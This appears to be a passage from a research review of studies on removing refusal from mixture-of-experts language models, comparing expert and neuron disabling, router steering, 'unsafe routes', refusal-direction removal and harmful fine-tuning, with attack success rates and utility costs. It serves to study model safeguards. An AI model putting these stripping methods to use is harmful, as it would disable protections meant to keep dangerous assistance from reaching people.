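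| Model | Unchanged | Routed experts only | Shared experts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 22.0% | 48.6% | 14.1% | 53.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 10.9% | 68.4% | 39.9% | 76.9% |
| OpenPangu-Pro-MoE | 6.1% | 24.9% | 50.2% | 73.1% |

The shared experts mattered more in Qwen1.5-MoE and OpenPangu, while the routed experts mattered more in DeepSeek-MoE and Hunyuan. Changing only DeepSeek-MoE's shared experts made it somewhat safer.

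Shared experts run on every token, as the feed-forward network in a dense model does, so they don't fit the argument that sparse routing concentrates refusal. In models where refusal depends mainly on shared experts, the weakness may be just as real, but sparse routing is not an obvious cause of it. Wu and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues, and their own earlier attack, NeuroStrike, as evidence that removing safety-related neurons can greatly raise attack success.

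### What the models lost

Wu and colleagues measured utility on five tests of language and reasoning and described the losses as limited. The averages mostly support them:

| Test | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 74.9% | 70.2% | 6% |
| RTE (inference between sentences) | 80.8% | 77.9% | 4% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 50.3% | 47.9% | 5% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 56.0% | 51.4% | 8% |
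| ARC (school science) | 59.4% | 52.8% | 11% |

Only the ARC loss is above 10%, the limit that Hossain and colleagues set for a different test. But some individual models lost much more. DeepSeek-MoE fell from 75.1% to 51.3% on grammar, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE fell from 63.9% to 43.1% on ARC. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept its ARC score of 92.3% but dropped from 88.6% to 74.2% on OpenBookQA.

A few of the starting scores were too low to be informative. Phi-3.5-MoE scored 13.0% on WinoGrande both before and after the attack, although guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%. The model probably had trouble with the test's format, and its score had little room to fall after the attack. None of the five tests measures how well a model gives the long, practical answers that a person seeking dangerous help would want.

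### Busy experts and influential experts

*Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) points out that most expert-level methods, including *SAFEX* and RASET (which fine-tunes selected experts), choose their targets by checking which experts activate on harmful requests. The paper tests whether this identifies the important experts.

The team compared two rankings of the experts in five MoE models. The frequency ranking ordered experts by how much more often the router picked them for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The sensitivity ranking ordered them by how much more their routing influenced the model's predictions for harmful text than for harmless text. The team then disabled experts from each ranking, tested the models on 100 new harmful requests, and labelled the answers by hand.

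Disabling experts from the sensitivity ranking reduced refusals more than disabling the same number from the frequency ranking in 24 of 25 comparisons, and more than the average of ten random selections in all 25. The difference was greatest in OLMoE, a small model with 6.9 billion parameters. Disabling 21 experts from the sensitivity ranking lowered its refusals from 34 to 9 out of 100, while disabling experts from the frequency ranking or at random increased them.

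Comparing equal numbers of experts is not perfectly fair, since one set may process more tokens than another. A repeat test therefore used sets that handled roughly equal shares of the tokens from harmful requests, between 1% and 5%. The sensitivity ranking again won 24 of 25 comparisons. At the 5% level in DeepSeek-MoE, it cut refusals by 28%, against 10% for the frequency ranking and 6% for random experts.

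The two rankings also tended to pick experts at different depths, so the team ran a third test with the same number of experts from each layer. The sensitivity ranking did better in 23 of 25 comparisons and tied in the other two. These comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same five models and the larger sets contain the smaller ones. Even so, the pattern is consistent enough to reject the assumption that the busiest experts are the ones refusal depends on.

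The same results limit how concentrated refusal can be. The table shows the largest reduction that the sensitivity ranking achieved in each model:

| Model | Experts disabled | Share of routed experts | Refusals per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 21 | 2.1% | 34 → 9 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 35 | 2.0% | 82 → 59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 | 0.9% | 94 → 74 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5 | 2.0% | 58 → 49 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 31 | 2.2% | 94 → 82 |

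Four of the five models kept more than 70% of their refusals. OLMoE is the exception, but it refused only a third of the requests to begin with, so its safeguard was already weak. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it took 57 experts to lower refusals about as much as *SAFEX* reports for 12. Ten experts from the frequency ranking lowered refusals only from 94 to 90. This is a reason to treat the figure of 12 with caution, but it isn't a failed replication, because the two studies used different requests and selection methods.

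A better ranking might find a smaller set of experts with a larger effect. The sensitivity measure is based on how well the model predicts the text of a request and includes nothing specific to refusal. Siddiky and colleagues found no incoherent answers but did not test the models' general abilities.

Marbut and colleagues also found that how often a model uses an expert on harmful requests is an unreliable guide to which experts matter for refusal. They used individual experts' outputs to calculate directions whose removal from the residual stream might suppress refusal, then compared experts used especially often or rarely on harmful requests with random ones. When the prompt included no safety instructions, the average attack success rates in Mixtral were 25% for the often or rarely used experts and 23% for the random ones. In OLMoE they were 27% and 28%. Only gpt-oss-20b showed a clear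 difference, 32% against 12%.

Even in gpt-oss-20b, the apparent specialisation depends partly on which experts researchers count. Marbut and colleagues first counted only the highest-scoring expert for each token, and a few experts came up much more often on harmful requests. But the model runs four experts per layer for each token, and the first receives only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When they counted all four, most of the concentration disappeared.

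### Whether one expert can produce a refusal

One result from Marbut and colleagues seems to support sufficiency. A direction calculated from a single well-chosen expert achieved, on average, 78% of the attack success of one calculated from a whole layer's output. The figure ranged from 27% to 112%, depending on the model and the instructions in its prompt.

The experiment shows that one expert's output contains much of the information needed to suppress refusal, but not that the expert produces refusal. The team changed the residual stream even for tokens that the router had not sent to that expert. All the experts in a layer also receive the same vector for a token. If that vector already marks a request as harmful, many experts' outputs will reflect that, which could be why random experts in Mixtral and OLMoE worked about as well as the selected ones.

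In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing directly whether refusal is concentrated in a few experts. They steered the router towards experts linked to safe answers. This raised the share of safe answers by up to 20 percentage points but did not make any model refuse any of 100 harmless requests. If one of those experts could produce refusal by itself, the steering should have caused at least some refusals of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues caused such refusals in dense models by adding the refusal direction. The experts linked to safe answers seem to strengthen a refusal that other parts of the network have already prompted.

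### What the controls leave open

Without a control, a fall in refusals could come from general disruption, whose effect is hard to guess because its size and even its direction vary between models. In Hunyuan, disabling random neurons within the targeted experts raised the attack success rate from 10.9% to 28.4%, while the same kind of change had no effect in gpt-oss-20b. In OLMoE, disabling random experts increased refusals.

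Disabling random experts is only a partial control when the experts being tested process more tokens than average. Disabling a heavily used expert redirects more tokens, so it may disturb the model more even if that expert has no special role in refusal. A stricter control disables other experts that process about as many tokens.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *Large Language Lobotomy*, included a random control when they silenced an average of 19.5% of the routed experts in eight models, raising the average attack success rate from 7.3% to 70.4%, compared with 16.9% for equally many random experts. The studies compare as follows:

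| Study | Parts changed | Random control | Equally busy control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFEX* | 2 to 12 experts | none when disabling experts | none |
| Wu and colleagues | 2.6% of neurons per targeted layer | yes | partial: random neurons in the same experts |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | the router's choice of experts | none in the main text | none in the main text |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | 19.5% of experts | yes | none |
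| Siddiky and colleagues | 3 to 57 experts | yes | yes |

The studies with controls support the claim that refusal depends on some parts of an MoE model much more than on others, but they give less support to the idea that those parts are a few experts. The attacks that removed most refusals changed either about a fifth of the experts or neurons scattered across many experts. Disabling about 2% of the experts or fewer usually left most refusals in place.

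Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form than the phrase "safety experts" suggests. gpt-oss-20b may come closest to the original claim, because the experts busiest on harmful requests seem to be the ones that matter for refusal. But Siddiky and colleagues did not include it among the five models in which they compared equally busy experts, so some of the effect of removing its busiest experts could be general disruption.

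## What the router and the rest of the network contribute to refusal

If refusal depended on a few experts, an attacker could disable it without altering them, by changing the router so that it stopped selecting them. Whether this would work, and whether the model would stay useful as premise 2 requires, depends on what the router responds to.

The router's role in refusal has two competing explanations. In the first, the router sends harmful requests to experts that specialise in refusing, so keeping requests away from those experts would remove the refusal and leave the rest of the model intact. In the second, the router sorts requests by topic, and whichever experts handle that topic produce the refusal. Sending a harmful request to other experts might avoid the refusal, but it would also bypass the experts that the model needs for a good answer.

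Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, describe the first picture as a common intuition and argue for the second.

### What the router responds to

Zhang and colleagues ran three tests, each comparing the router's choices for pairs of texts. One of their two measures was overlap, the number of experts that two texts share among the eight each uses most in a layer, averaged over the layers, with a maximum of 8. Two random sets of eight would share an average of 2 experts in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, and 0.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128.

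The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the weights $p$ and $q$ that the router gives to all the experts in a layer:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

It is zero when the weights are identical and grows as they differ.

The first test paired each harmful request with two answers, a refusal and a compliant one. The team fed both texts to the model and recorded the routing of the answer tokens. As a control, it compared refusals of different harmful requests:

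| Model | Overlap, same request refused or answered | Overlap, different requests both refused | Divergence, same request | Divergence, different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

If refusals had their own experts, two refusals should share more experts than a refusal and a compliant answer do. In all three models they shared fewer, although the difference was small in Qwen3. However, these figures are averages over whole answers. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens, and averaging could hide a different route used only for those tokens.

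In the second test, the team added an instruction meant to make the model refuse to ordinary coding and translation requests. The overlap between the original and altered requests was 7.04 for coding and 7.68 for translation, but only 2.93 between coding and translation requests that both carried the instruction. The divergences were 0.010 and 0.035 when the topic stayed the same, and 0.338 when it changed.

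This is weaker evidence than the first test. A model that refuses because its prompt tells it to may not be using the refusal it learned in safety training. The original and altered requests also share most of their words, so a router that responded only to words would treat them alike, whereas coding and translation are very different tasks.

The third test paired harmful requests with harmless ones of similar wording. For example, a request for plans to turn a city into ruins became a request for plans to build a beautiful city. The average divergence within pairs was 0.101, compared with 0.236 between random harmful requests and 0.228 between random harmless ones. Changing the intent therefore produced more than 40% as much divergence as changing the whole request. But the team wrote the pairs by hand and lists only seven, and some of the rewrites changed the subject as well as the intent.

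Other studies also find that harmful and harmless requests use many of the same experts. In each of the five models that Siddiky and colleagues studied, the ten experts used most on harmful requests and the ten used most on harmless ones shared four to seven experts. Harmful requests used a somewhat narrower range of experts in every model. Models where this difference was larger tended to lose more refusals when the team disabled experts, but with only five models, that could be chance (p = 0.083). *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found that 174 of Mixtral's 256 experts accounted for 80% of the routing on harmful prompts, and 176 on harmless ones, though it used only ten prompts of each kind.

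"Topic" only loosely describes what the router follows. Zhou and colleagues found that experts with more of the neurons important to a domain also tended to receive more of that domain's tokens, with median correlations between 0.42 and 0.71 across their models. But Lasy and colleagues found that one expert often serves several unrelated topics. The evidence suggests that routing follows the content of a text much more closely than it follows whether the model refuses.

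### Why rerouted models give poor answers

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five to eight experts in each of five models and kept the router fixed. This raised the average attack success rate from 3.1% to 78.6%, or to 50.5% when answers also had to be coherent, on topic and specific. By the stricter measure, the success rate in DeepSeek-V2-Lite was 61.5% when they tuned the experts they had selected and 8.2% when they tuned the same number of random experts.

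They also tested Fayyaz and colleagues' method of steering the router without changing the experts. Its average attack success rate was 47.1%. Excluding empty, repetitive and garbled answers lowered the rate to 26.6%, and also excluding vague or off-topic answers lowered it to 12.9%. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent successes would therefore have been of little use.

The second picture explains this well. A rerouted token may miss some of the experts that contribute to refusal, but it also misses experts suited to its content, so the model may stop refusing without being able to answer properly. In one example from the paper, a model asked for a weapon guide wrote about a flour bomb instead.

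The stricter count seems to be the better measure. It matched the majority label on 94.7% of the 150 answers that three members of the team labelled by hand. The count that checked only for harmful content and coherent text matched on 76.7%, mostly because it included too many answers.

The comparison may still favour tuning, because the team ran Fayyaz and colleagues' method with its default settings but adjusted its own method for each model. The two methods also differed less in how much they damaged general abilities than in the quality of the harmful answers they produced. Average MMLU scores fell from 69.9% to 59.0% with rerouting and to 62.4% with tuning.

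Answer length may explain part of this. A multiple-choice question takes only a letter to answer, while a harmful request may take hundreds of tokens, each of which passes through the altered routing and builds on any earlier mistakes. If so, multiple-choice tests understate how much rerouting degrades the answers an attacker wants.

The same tests provide the utility measurement missing from *SAFEX*. When Zhang and colleagues disabled experts using the *SAFEX* method, average MMLU scores fell to 45.4%, a relative loss of 35%. Disabling whole experts therefore probably eliminates some refusals by damaging the model generally.

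### Whether unsafe routes contradict this

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They report that MoE models contain "unsafe routes", meaning sets of expert choices that turn a refusal into a harmful answer without any change to the experts' weights. They searched for such routes in two ways. One was to find a single change to the routing in five layers and use it for every question. The other was to search separately for each question, across all its tokens and the model's layers. The attack success rates on a standard set of harmful requests were as follows:

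| Model | Unchanged | One change for all questions | Separate search for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15% | 79% | 94% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 40% | 68% | 91% |
| OLMoE | 0% | 34% | 86% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7% | 37% | 88% |

As a control, random changes to the routing in five layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave an attack success rate of 24%, so disruption alone explains little of the rise to 79%. A routing change found with a different set of requests still gave 69%, so the effect was not specific to the test questions.

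The last column averages 90%, but it is not comparable with the others because the search could make up to five attempts at each question and keep the one that a judge accepted. With a single attempt, the rate for DeepSeek-V2-Lite was 85% instead of 94%. Each new question also needs its own search, so the method gets particular answers out of a model without removing its safeguard.

Jiang and colleagues tested how the single change affected DeepSeek-V2-Lite's other abilities. Its answers on TruthfulQA were almost as truthful and informative as before, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 56% to between 31% and 34%, depending on which requests the team used to find the change. Changing only two layers left mathematics accuracy roughly intact, but the attack success rate was 53%. At least in this model, the routing change that removed most refusals also damaged the multi-step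 reasoning that an attacker might want.

The attack success rates may also be somewhat too high. Jiang and colleagues used judging instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. Those instructions require specific details, but when Zhang and colleagues tested JailbreakBench's judge, it labeled 73% of answers harmful, compared with 59% by majority vote of their human labelers. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Fayyaz and colleagues' method scored 66% in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 15.5% under Zhang and colleagues' strict count. Applying that count to the unsafe routes might lower their scores too.

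Both papers can still be right, because Zhang and colleagues measured where the router normally sends tokens, while Jiang and colleagues measured what happens when someone sends them elsewhere. If refusal arises inside the experts that normally handle a topic, some other combination of experts may well produce less of it. Finding such a combination therefore doesn't show that the router normally sends harmful requests to experts that specialize in refusal.

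Jiang and colleagues' explanation is compatible with the second picture. They suggest that safety training mainly affects the experts that the router often uses and leaves the others poorly trained to refuse, so a route through those other experts could avoid refusal. They propose training more of the experts on safety data, which would also test the explanation, but they have not tried it.

Another experiment helps explain how changing a token's route could affect refusal so strongly. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B through experts that the model normally uses for a certain format or subject. Sending a colon in computer code through the experts for colons in clock times raised the share of digits in the text that followed from 9% to 79%. When they forced a random set of experts instead, the share was 2%.

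Changing the subject was much harder. Sending neutral text through experts associated with religion made religious words about seven times as likely as sending it through a random set of experts, but the total probability of religious words was still below 1%. For money, the team also checked the generated text and found no larger a share of money words than with random experts.

The difference seems to arise because one digit makes another more likely. Forcing the route for only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. Refusal may behave more like a format than a subject, since it tends to begin with a stock phrase that affects everything after it. Rerouting that changes the first few words could therefore change the whole answer. Athmaram and colleagues did not test refusal, so this is only an inference from their results.

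### What the rest of the network contributes

The routing experiments cannot show how much of refusal lies outside the experts. Marbut and colleagues addressed this in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE by comparing a refusal direction taken from the full output of a layer, which includes everything in the residual stream at that point, with one taken from the output of the experts alone. If the experts produced all of the refusal signal, suppressing either direction should work about equally well.

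The direction from a whole layer worked much as one does in dense models, so the changing combinations of experts did not prevent the attack. However, *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several methods from dense models did poorly on Mixtral unless they preserved its original routing.

When Marbut and colleagues could search across layers for the best expert, a direction from that one expert reached 78% of the whole-layer method's attack success rate. When they had to choose an expert from the layer where the whole-layer method worked best, the figure fell to 54%. Combining all the experts that the router selected in that layer raised it only to 61%.

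Those percentages include harmful answers that the models gave before anyone changed them. In OLMoE without safety instructions, for example, an intervention with no effect would have scored 71%. A fairer measure subtracts the original rate $a_0$ from both the rate with one expert's direction, $a_{\text{expert}}$, and the rate with the whole layer's, $a_{\text{layer}}$:

$$\frac{a_{\text{expert}} - a_0}{a_{\text{layer}} - a_0}$$

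The averages are then about 73% with a free choice of layer and 45% with a fixed one. They conceal large differences between models, which the attack success rates make clearer:

| Model | Safety instructions in the prompt | Unchanged | Whole layer | One expert, any layer | One expert, fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | none | 10% | 94% | 73% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-20b | brief | 0% | 66% | 74% | 35% |
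| gpt-oss-20b | fuller | 0% | 83% | 28% | 13% |
| Mixtral | none | 46% | 92% | 88% | 45% |
| Mixtral | brief | 8% | 77% | 21% | 7% |
| Mixtral | fuller | 6% | 77% | 72% | 1% |
| OLMoE | none | 64% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| OLMoE | brief | 35% | 94% | 79% | 94% |
| OLMoE | fuller | 52% | 93% | 75% | 88% |

In Mixtral, one expert's direction from the fixed layer had no effect. In OLMoE it worked about as well as the whole layer, but OLMoE refused relatively little to begin with. In gpt-oss-20b it worked fairly well without safety instructions and poorly with the fuller ones.

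Marbut and colleagues interpret the gap between the whole layer and its experts as refusal signal that bypasses the experts. They suggest that the experts carry the refusal a model learned in training, while attention brings in information about refusing from the prompt. That would explain why expert directions did worse in gpt-oss-20b when the prompt included safety instructions. They have not tested this by isolating attention, and the results were less regular when the layer was chosen freely.

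Marbut and colleagues ranked experts by how differently the router used them on harmful and harmless requests. The expert whose direction worked best ranked anywhere from 3rd to 68th. In Mixtral with safety instructions, attacks using experts that stood out in the routing succeeded less often than attacks using random experts. Average success rates were 4% versus 21% with the brief instructions and 6% versus 13% with the fuller ones.

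One possible reason is that these experts help the model recognise harm but do not produce the refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026), who work for the company Gödel Machines, found evidence that recognition and refusal are separate in Sarvam-30B, an MoE model for English and the main Indian languages. They found a direction in the middle of the network that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and was nearly the same in all six languages tested. The change that accompanied a refusal was largest in the final layers, and its direction was almost unrelated to the first.

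Recognising harm still helps cause refusal. Strengthening the harm direction at every step of an answer made the model refuse 65% of harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random change of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

The team estimated that the expert layers near the end of the network, including a shared expert, added most of the refusal signal, while attention in the last layer reduced it. Attention may therefore support refusal in one part of a network and weaken it in another. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the team also found that late expert layers promoted refusal and attention opposed it. These estimates are approximate, and the paper tested only changes meant to make the models refuse more.

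The experts involved also depended on the language. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely linked to harmful requests, then compared the lists for English and the Indian languages. In the middle of Sarvam-30B, 43% of the experts on either list were on both. In the last layer, the overlap was 3%, about what chance would produce. This is hard to reconcile with the first picture, in which a fixed set of experts produces refusals.

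### A distribution that fits the results

In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), Shi, Chen and Shen of Continuum AI studied refusal in an MoE model with 320 billion parameters. They found that no single group of weights accounted for much of the refusal, and that most of the effect appeared only when they changed all the groups together.

That would be puzzling if refusal were the sum of separate pieces, each responsible for its own share of refused requests. It makes more sense if many parts of the network contribute to the same signal and the model refuses whenever the total is high enough. Let $c_i$ be the contribution of part $i$ and $\theta$ the level needed for a refusal. The model refuses when

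$$\sum_i c_i > \theta$$

Suppose three groups of parts each add 0.4 to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score is above 0.3. Removing one group leaves 0.8 and removing two leaves 0.4, so the model still refuses unless all three are removed. If researchers removed only one group at a time, they would conclude that none of them mattered much.

Requests would differ in how far they exceeded the threshold. A request that drew 0.11 from each of the three groups would total 0.33, just above the threshold of 0.3, so removing any one group would stop the refusal. This could be why disabling 1% or 2% of the experts removes some refusals but leaves most in place.

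This arrangement would also explain why suppressing a single direction works in both dense and MoE models. Contributions from many experts, shared experts and attention can all point the same way in the residual stream, so erasing that direction removes them together. Refusal can therefore depend on weights throughout the network while occupying a very small part of the model's internal activity.

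The real distribution is more complicated. Some parts of the network reduce refusal, later contributions depend on earlier ones, and more than one direction may be involved. Wu and colleagues' results for shared experts and individual neurons suggest that the contributions are also unequal. The balance seems to change with the topic, the language and the instructions in the prompt.

The evidence for premise 2 depends on which part of the model an attacker changes. It is weakest for changes to the router alone, which tend to leave a model that answers badly or, in the case of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, has lost much of its mathematical ability. Changing what the selected experts compute damages the model's abilities less. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average MMLU score by about 11%, just over the 10% loss that Hossain and colleagues allow on a related test. But the attack that worked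 most consistently across Marbut and colleagues' three models came from research on dense models and did not depend on picking out any experts.

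## Whether mixture-of-experts models are cheaper to strip than dense ones

Several attacks remove much of an MoE model's refusal by changing a small part of it. Premise 3 also requires these attacks to take less effort than stripping a comparable dense model. Most studies of these attacks tested no dense models, so they cannot show whether this is true. The few existing comparisons give premise 3 little support. If anything, they suggest that dense models are slightly easier to strip, but none of them isolates the effect of the architecture.

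### Similar attacks on both designs

*NeuroStrike* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) disabled neurons linked to refusal in 11 dense models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On average, disabling 0.4% of the neurons in the targeted layers raised the attack success rate from 12.1% to 76.9%. *GateBreaker*, a similar, later attack by five of the same six researchers, disabled 2.6% in eight MoE models and reached 64.9%.

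Two of the dense models already answered many harmful requests before the attack. Without them, the average rate still rose from 2.0% to 75.3%.

The dense models therefore lost more of their refusal behavior after what looks like a smaller change. *NeuroStrike* had suggested that an MoE design might make such attacks harder because it divides the feed-forward network among experts. The later *GateBreaker* paper argues that MoE models are more exposed, but the two sets of results fit the earlier suggestion better.

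The share of neurons is a poor measure, however, because it depends on how strict a cut-off the researchers choose. GateBreaker's main results use a looser cut-off, and its average success rate fell to 42.5% with a stricter one. With a looser cut-off, the success rate for dense models was about 82% in the ten that still gave proper answers. The dense models were more vulnerable at both levels, although the cut-offs are only roughly equivalent because the papers score neurons differently. The dense-model paper also reports its share inconsistently, as 0.4% in one place and 1.4% in another.

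Both teams report their main results on the same set of more than 300 harmful requests, so the requests cannot explain the gap, but the judging might. GateBreaker used a second judge, and a person to exclude gibberish, which may have lowered its rates. The models also differ in developer, size, age and safety training. After the attacks, success rates ranged from 41.2% to 89.1% among the dense models and from 53.6% to 80.2% among the MoE models. The 12-point gap between the averages could easily come from the choice of models.

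The attacks did similar damage to ordinary abilities. On the five tests that both papers used, the dense models lost an average of 3.2 points and the MoE models 4.2. Both attacks also worked on fine-tuned versions of a model without a new search for neurons, so an attacker can reuse earlier work with either design. Success rates rose from 25.1% to 78.5% in the dense versions and from about 18% to about 67% in the MoE versions.

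### Tests that include both designs

*MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of reliability, paired small MoE models with dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token, up to about 3.5 billion. After the same training on about 50,000 everyday instructions, the MoE models responded to harmful requests about as safely as the dense ones, and more safely in the smallest pair. They were also more accurate, by an average of 2.41% on deliberately difficult language tests and 1.92% on text in unfamiliar styles.

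This is evidence against the idea that MoE models are generally less reliable. But the team did not try to strip safeguards from any of the models, and had left safety examples out of the instructions, so there was little trained refusal to remove. When the team added 500 safety examples, the MoE models improved more than the dense ones. A model that learns to refuse quickly might also lose that behavior quickly, but the study did not test this.

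A later study applied one method of stripping to both designs. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, removed a refusal direction from 15 dense and 9 MoE models, using the same data and settings throughout. The authors work for Cracken AI, a company that wanted a model for authorised hacking tests, so they concentrated on cybersecurity. They sorted the models by how much refusal each one lost:

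| Susceptibility | Dense models | MoE models |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 4 |
| Partial | 4 | 3 |
| Resistant | 3 | 2 |

The median dense model lost more refusal than the median MoE model, but the two designs have nearly the same spread and their ranges overlap substantially. The paper describes one MoE model as fully resistant and another as collapsed, yet its list of models puts both in the middle group. Moving them to match those descriptions would not change the overall comparison.

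The study does not measure the least effort needed to strip each model. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can strip some of the models that resisted theirs. They also suggest that redundant experts can partly compensate for the change, so their method may suit MoE models less well than dense ones. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss refusals in unusual wording.

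Safety training predicted the results better than architecture did. Refusal rates typically fell by about 30 percentage points in models whose training relied on direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found a similar effect with the architecture held constant. It made identical changes to versions of one small model that had different safety training, and some kept far more of their refusal than others.

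In Hadetskyi and colleagues' study, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-32B are nearly a matched pair, with the same developer, a similar total size and the same listed type of safety training. Both fell into the middle group. But the dense Qwen3-8B lost 38.9 points of refusal, while the dense Qwen3-14B lost only 1.4. Because dense models from one family can differ this much, a single pair is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

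Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, call MoE models "particularly susceptible" to harmful fine-tuning, but they tested eight MoE models and no dense ones. In the five larger models, fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples raised the share of unsafe answers from 1–7% to 67–84%. Yang and colleagues had reached at least 98% in dense models with 100 examples. These results give no reason to think that dense models are more resistant, but because the tests differ, they don't show that dense models are less resistant either.

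### Memory, time and skill

Hardware costs tend to make dense models easier to strip than MoE models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that an MoE model needs memory for all its parameters, not just the few it uses for each token.

If a model has $N$ parameters and each takes up $b$ bytes, its weights fill

$$M = N \times b$$

At one byte per parameter, an MoE model with 750 billion parameters needs 750 gigabytes of memory, and a dense model with 70 billion needs 70. Hadetskyi and colleagues used a machine with eight GPUs and 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, or about 138 gigabytes per GPU. The dense model would fit on one of those GPUs and the MoE model would need six, not counting the extra memory any model needs while it runs.

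This is mostly a cost of using the model, stripped or not. A person who already has six such GPUs for ordinary work pays nothing extra for the memory. Anyone else lacks the hardware to run even a model that someone else has stripped at full speed, but can rent it.

MoE models save time. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compared dense and MoE Qwen models from two generations on security tasks. The median run took 2,777 seconds with the dense Qwen 3.5 model and 538 seconds with the MoE one. For Qwen 3.6, the medians were 4,492 and 619 seconds. That speed would help an attacker who needs to test many versions of a stripped model.

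How a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design affects the skill needed to strip safeguards depends on the method. Shi and colleagues found that the usual procedure for removing a refusal direction from dense models worked poorly on their 320-billion-parameter MoE model. On a scale from 0 to 1, it reduced refusal by 0.066, compared with 0.776 after they adapted it. The original procedure failed without any sign of a problem, so a less experienced person might not have known what to fix. Wu and colleagues also had to rewrite parts of several models' software before GateBreaker could work on individual experts. These obstacles are much smaller for people who use a finished attack than for whoever develops it.

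Ordinary fine-tuning of MoE models seems to need little special knowledge. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), settings chosen on dense models also worked on larger MoE models without further adjustment. The models were trained for ordinary tasks rather than to remove safeguards, but Kim and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from MoE models too.

Training more of a model does not always make the stripped version more useful. When Zhang and colleagues tuned all the experts in an MoE model instead of a few, the run took about 51 hours, and the model then scored 15.2% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. Tuning only a few experts evidently saves time, but the test did not include a dense model for comparison.

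### Size and modularity

The memory example compares models that differ in size as well as in design. A dense model with 750 billion parameters helps to separate the two. Suppose that the MoE model uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token:

| | Dense, 70 billion | Dense, 750 billion | MoE, 750 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory at one byte per parameter | 70 GB | 750 GB | 750 GB |
| Parameters used per token | 70 billion | 750 billion | 40 billion |

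Going from the small dense model to the large one shows the effect of size. Going from the large dense model to the MoE model shows the effect of modularity. If $C$ is a cost and the number in brackets is the model's size in billions of parameters, then

$$C_{\text{dense}}(70) - C_{\text{MoE}}(750) = \big[C_{\text{dense}}(70) - C_{\text{dense}}(750)\big] + \big[C_{\text{dense}}(750) - C_{\text{MoE}}(750)\big]$$

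The MoE model needs 680 GB more memory than the dense one, entirely because it is larger. It uses 30 billion fewer parameters per token, because its larger size would add 680 billion but modularity saves 710 billion.

In practice, the effects of modularity and size are hard to separate, because MoE designs make such large models practical by reducing the computation they need. Without an MoE design, a developer would probably release a smaller dense model, not one with 750 billion parameters. Modularity therefore raises the memory needed indirectly, by encouraging developers to build larger models.

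Size does not seem to make refusal itself harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues ran preliminary tests on two larger dense models. After harmful fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. For Qwen3, the scores were 0.86 at 32 billion parameters and 0.81 at 8 billion. Among MoE models, GateBreaker had a success rate of 69.0% on gpt-oss-120b and 80.2% on gpt-oss-20b. The larger model lost slightly less of its refusal, but it still lost most of it.

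### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test would start with three models trained on the same text and given the same safety training. One would be an MoE model that has, for example, 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them for each token. The others would be a dense model with 1 billion parameters, to match the MoE model's compute per token, and a dense model with 7 billion, to match its memory.

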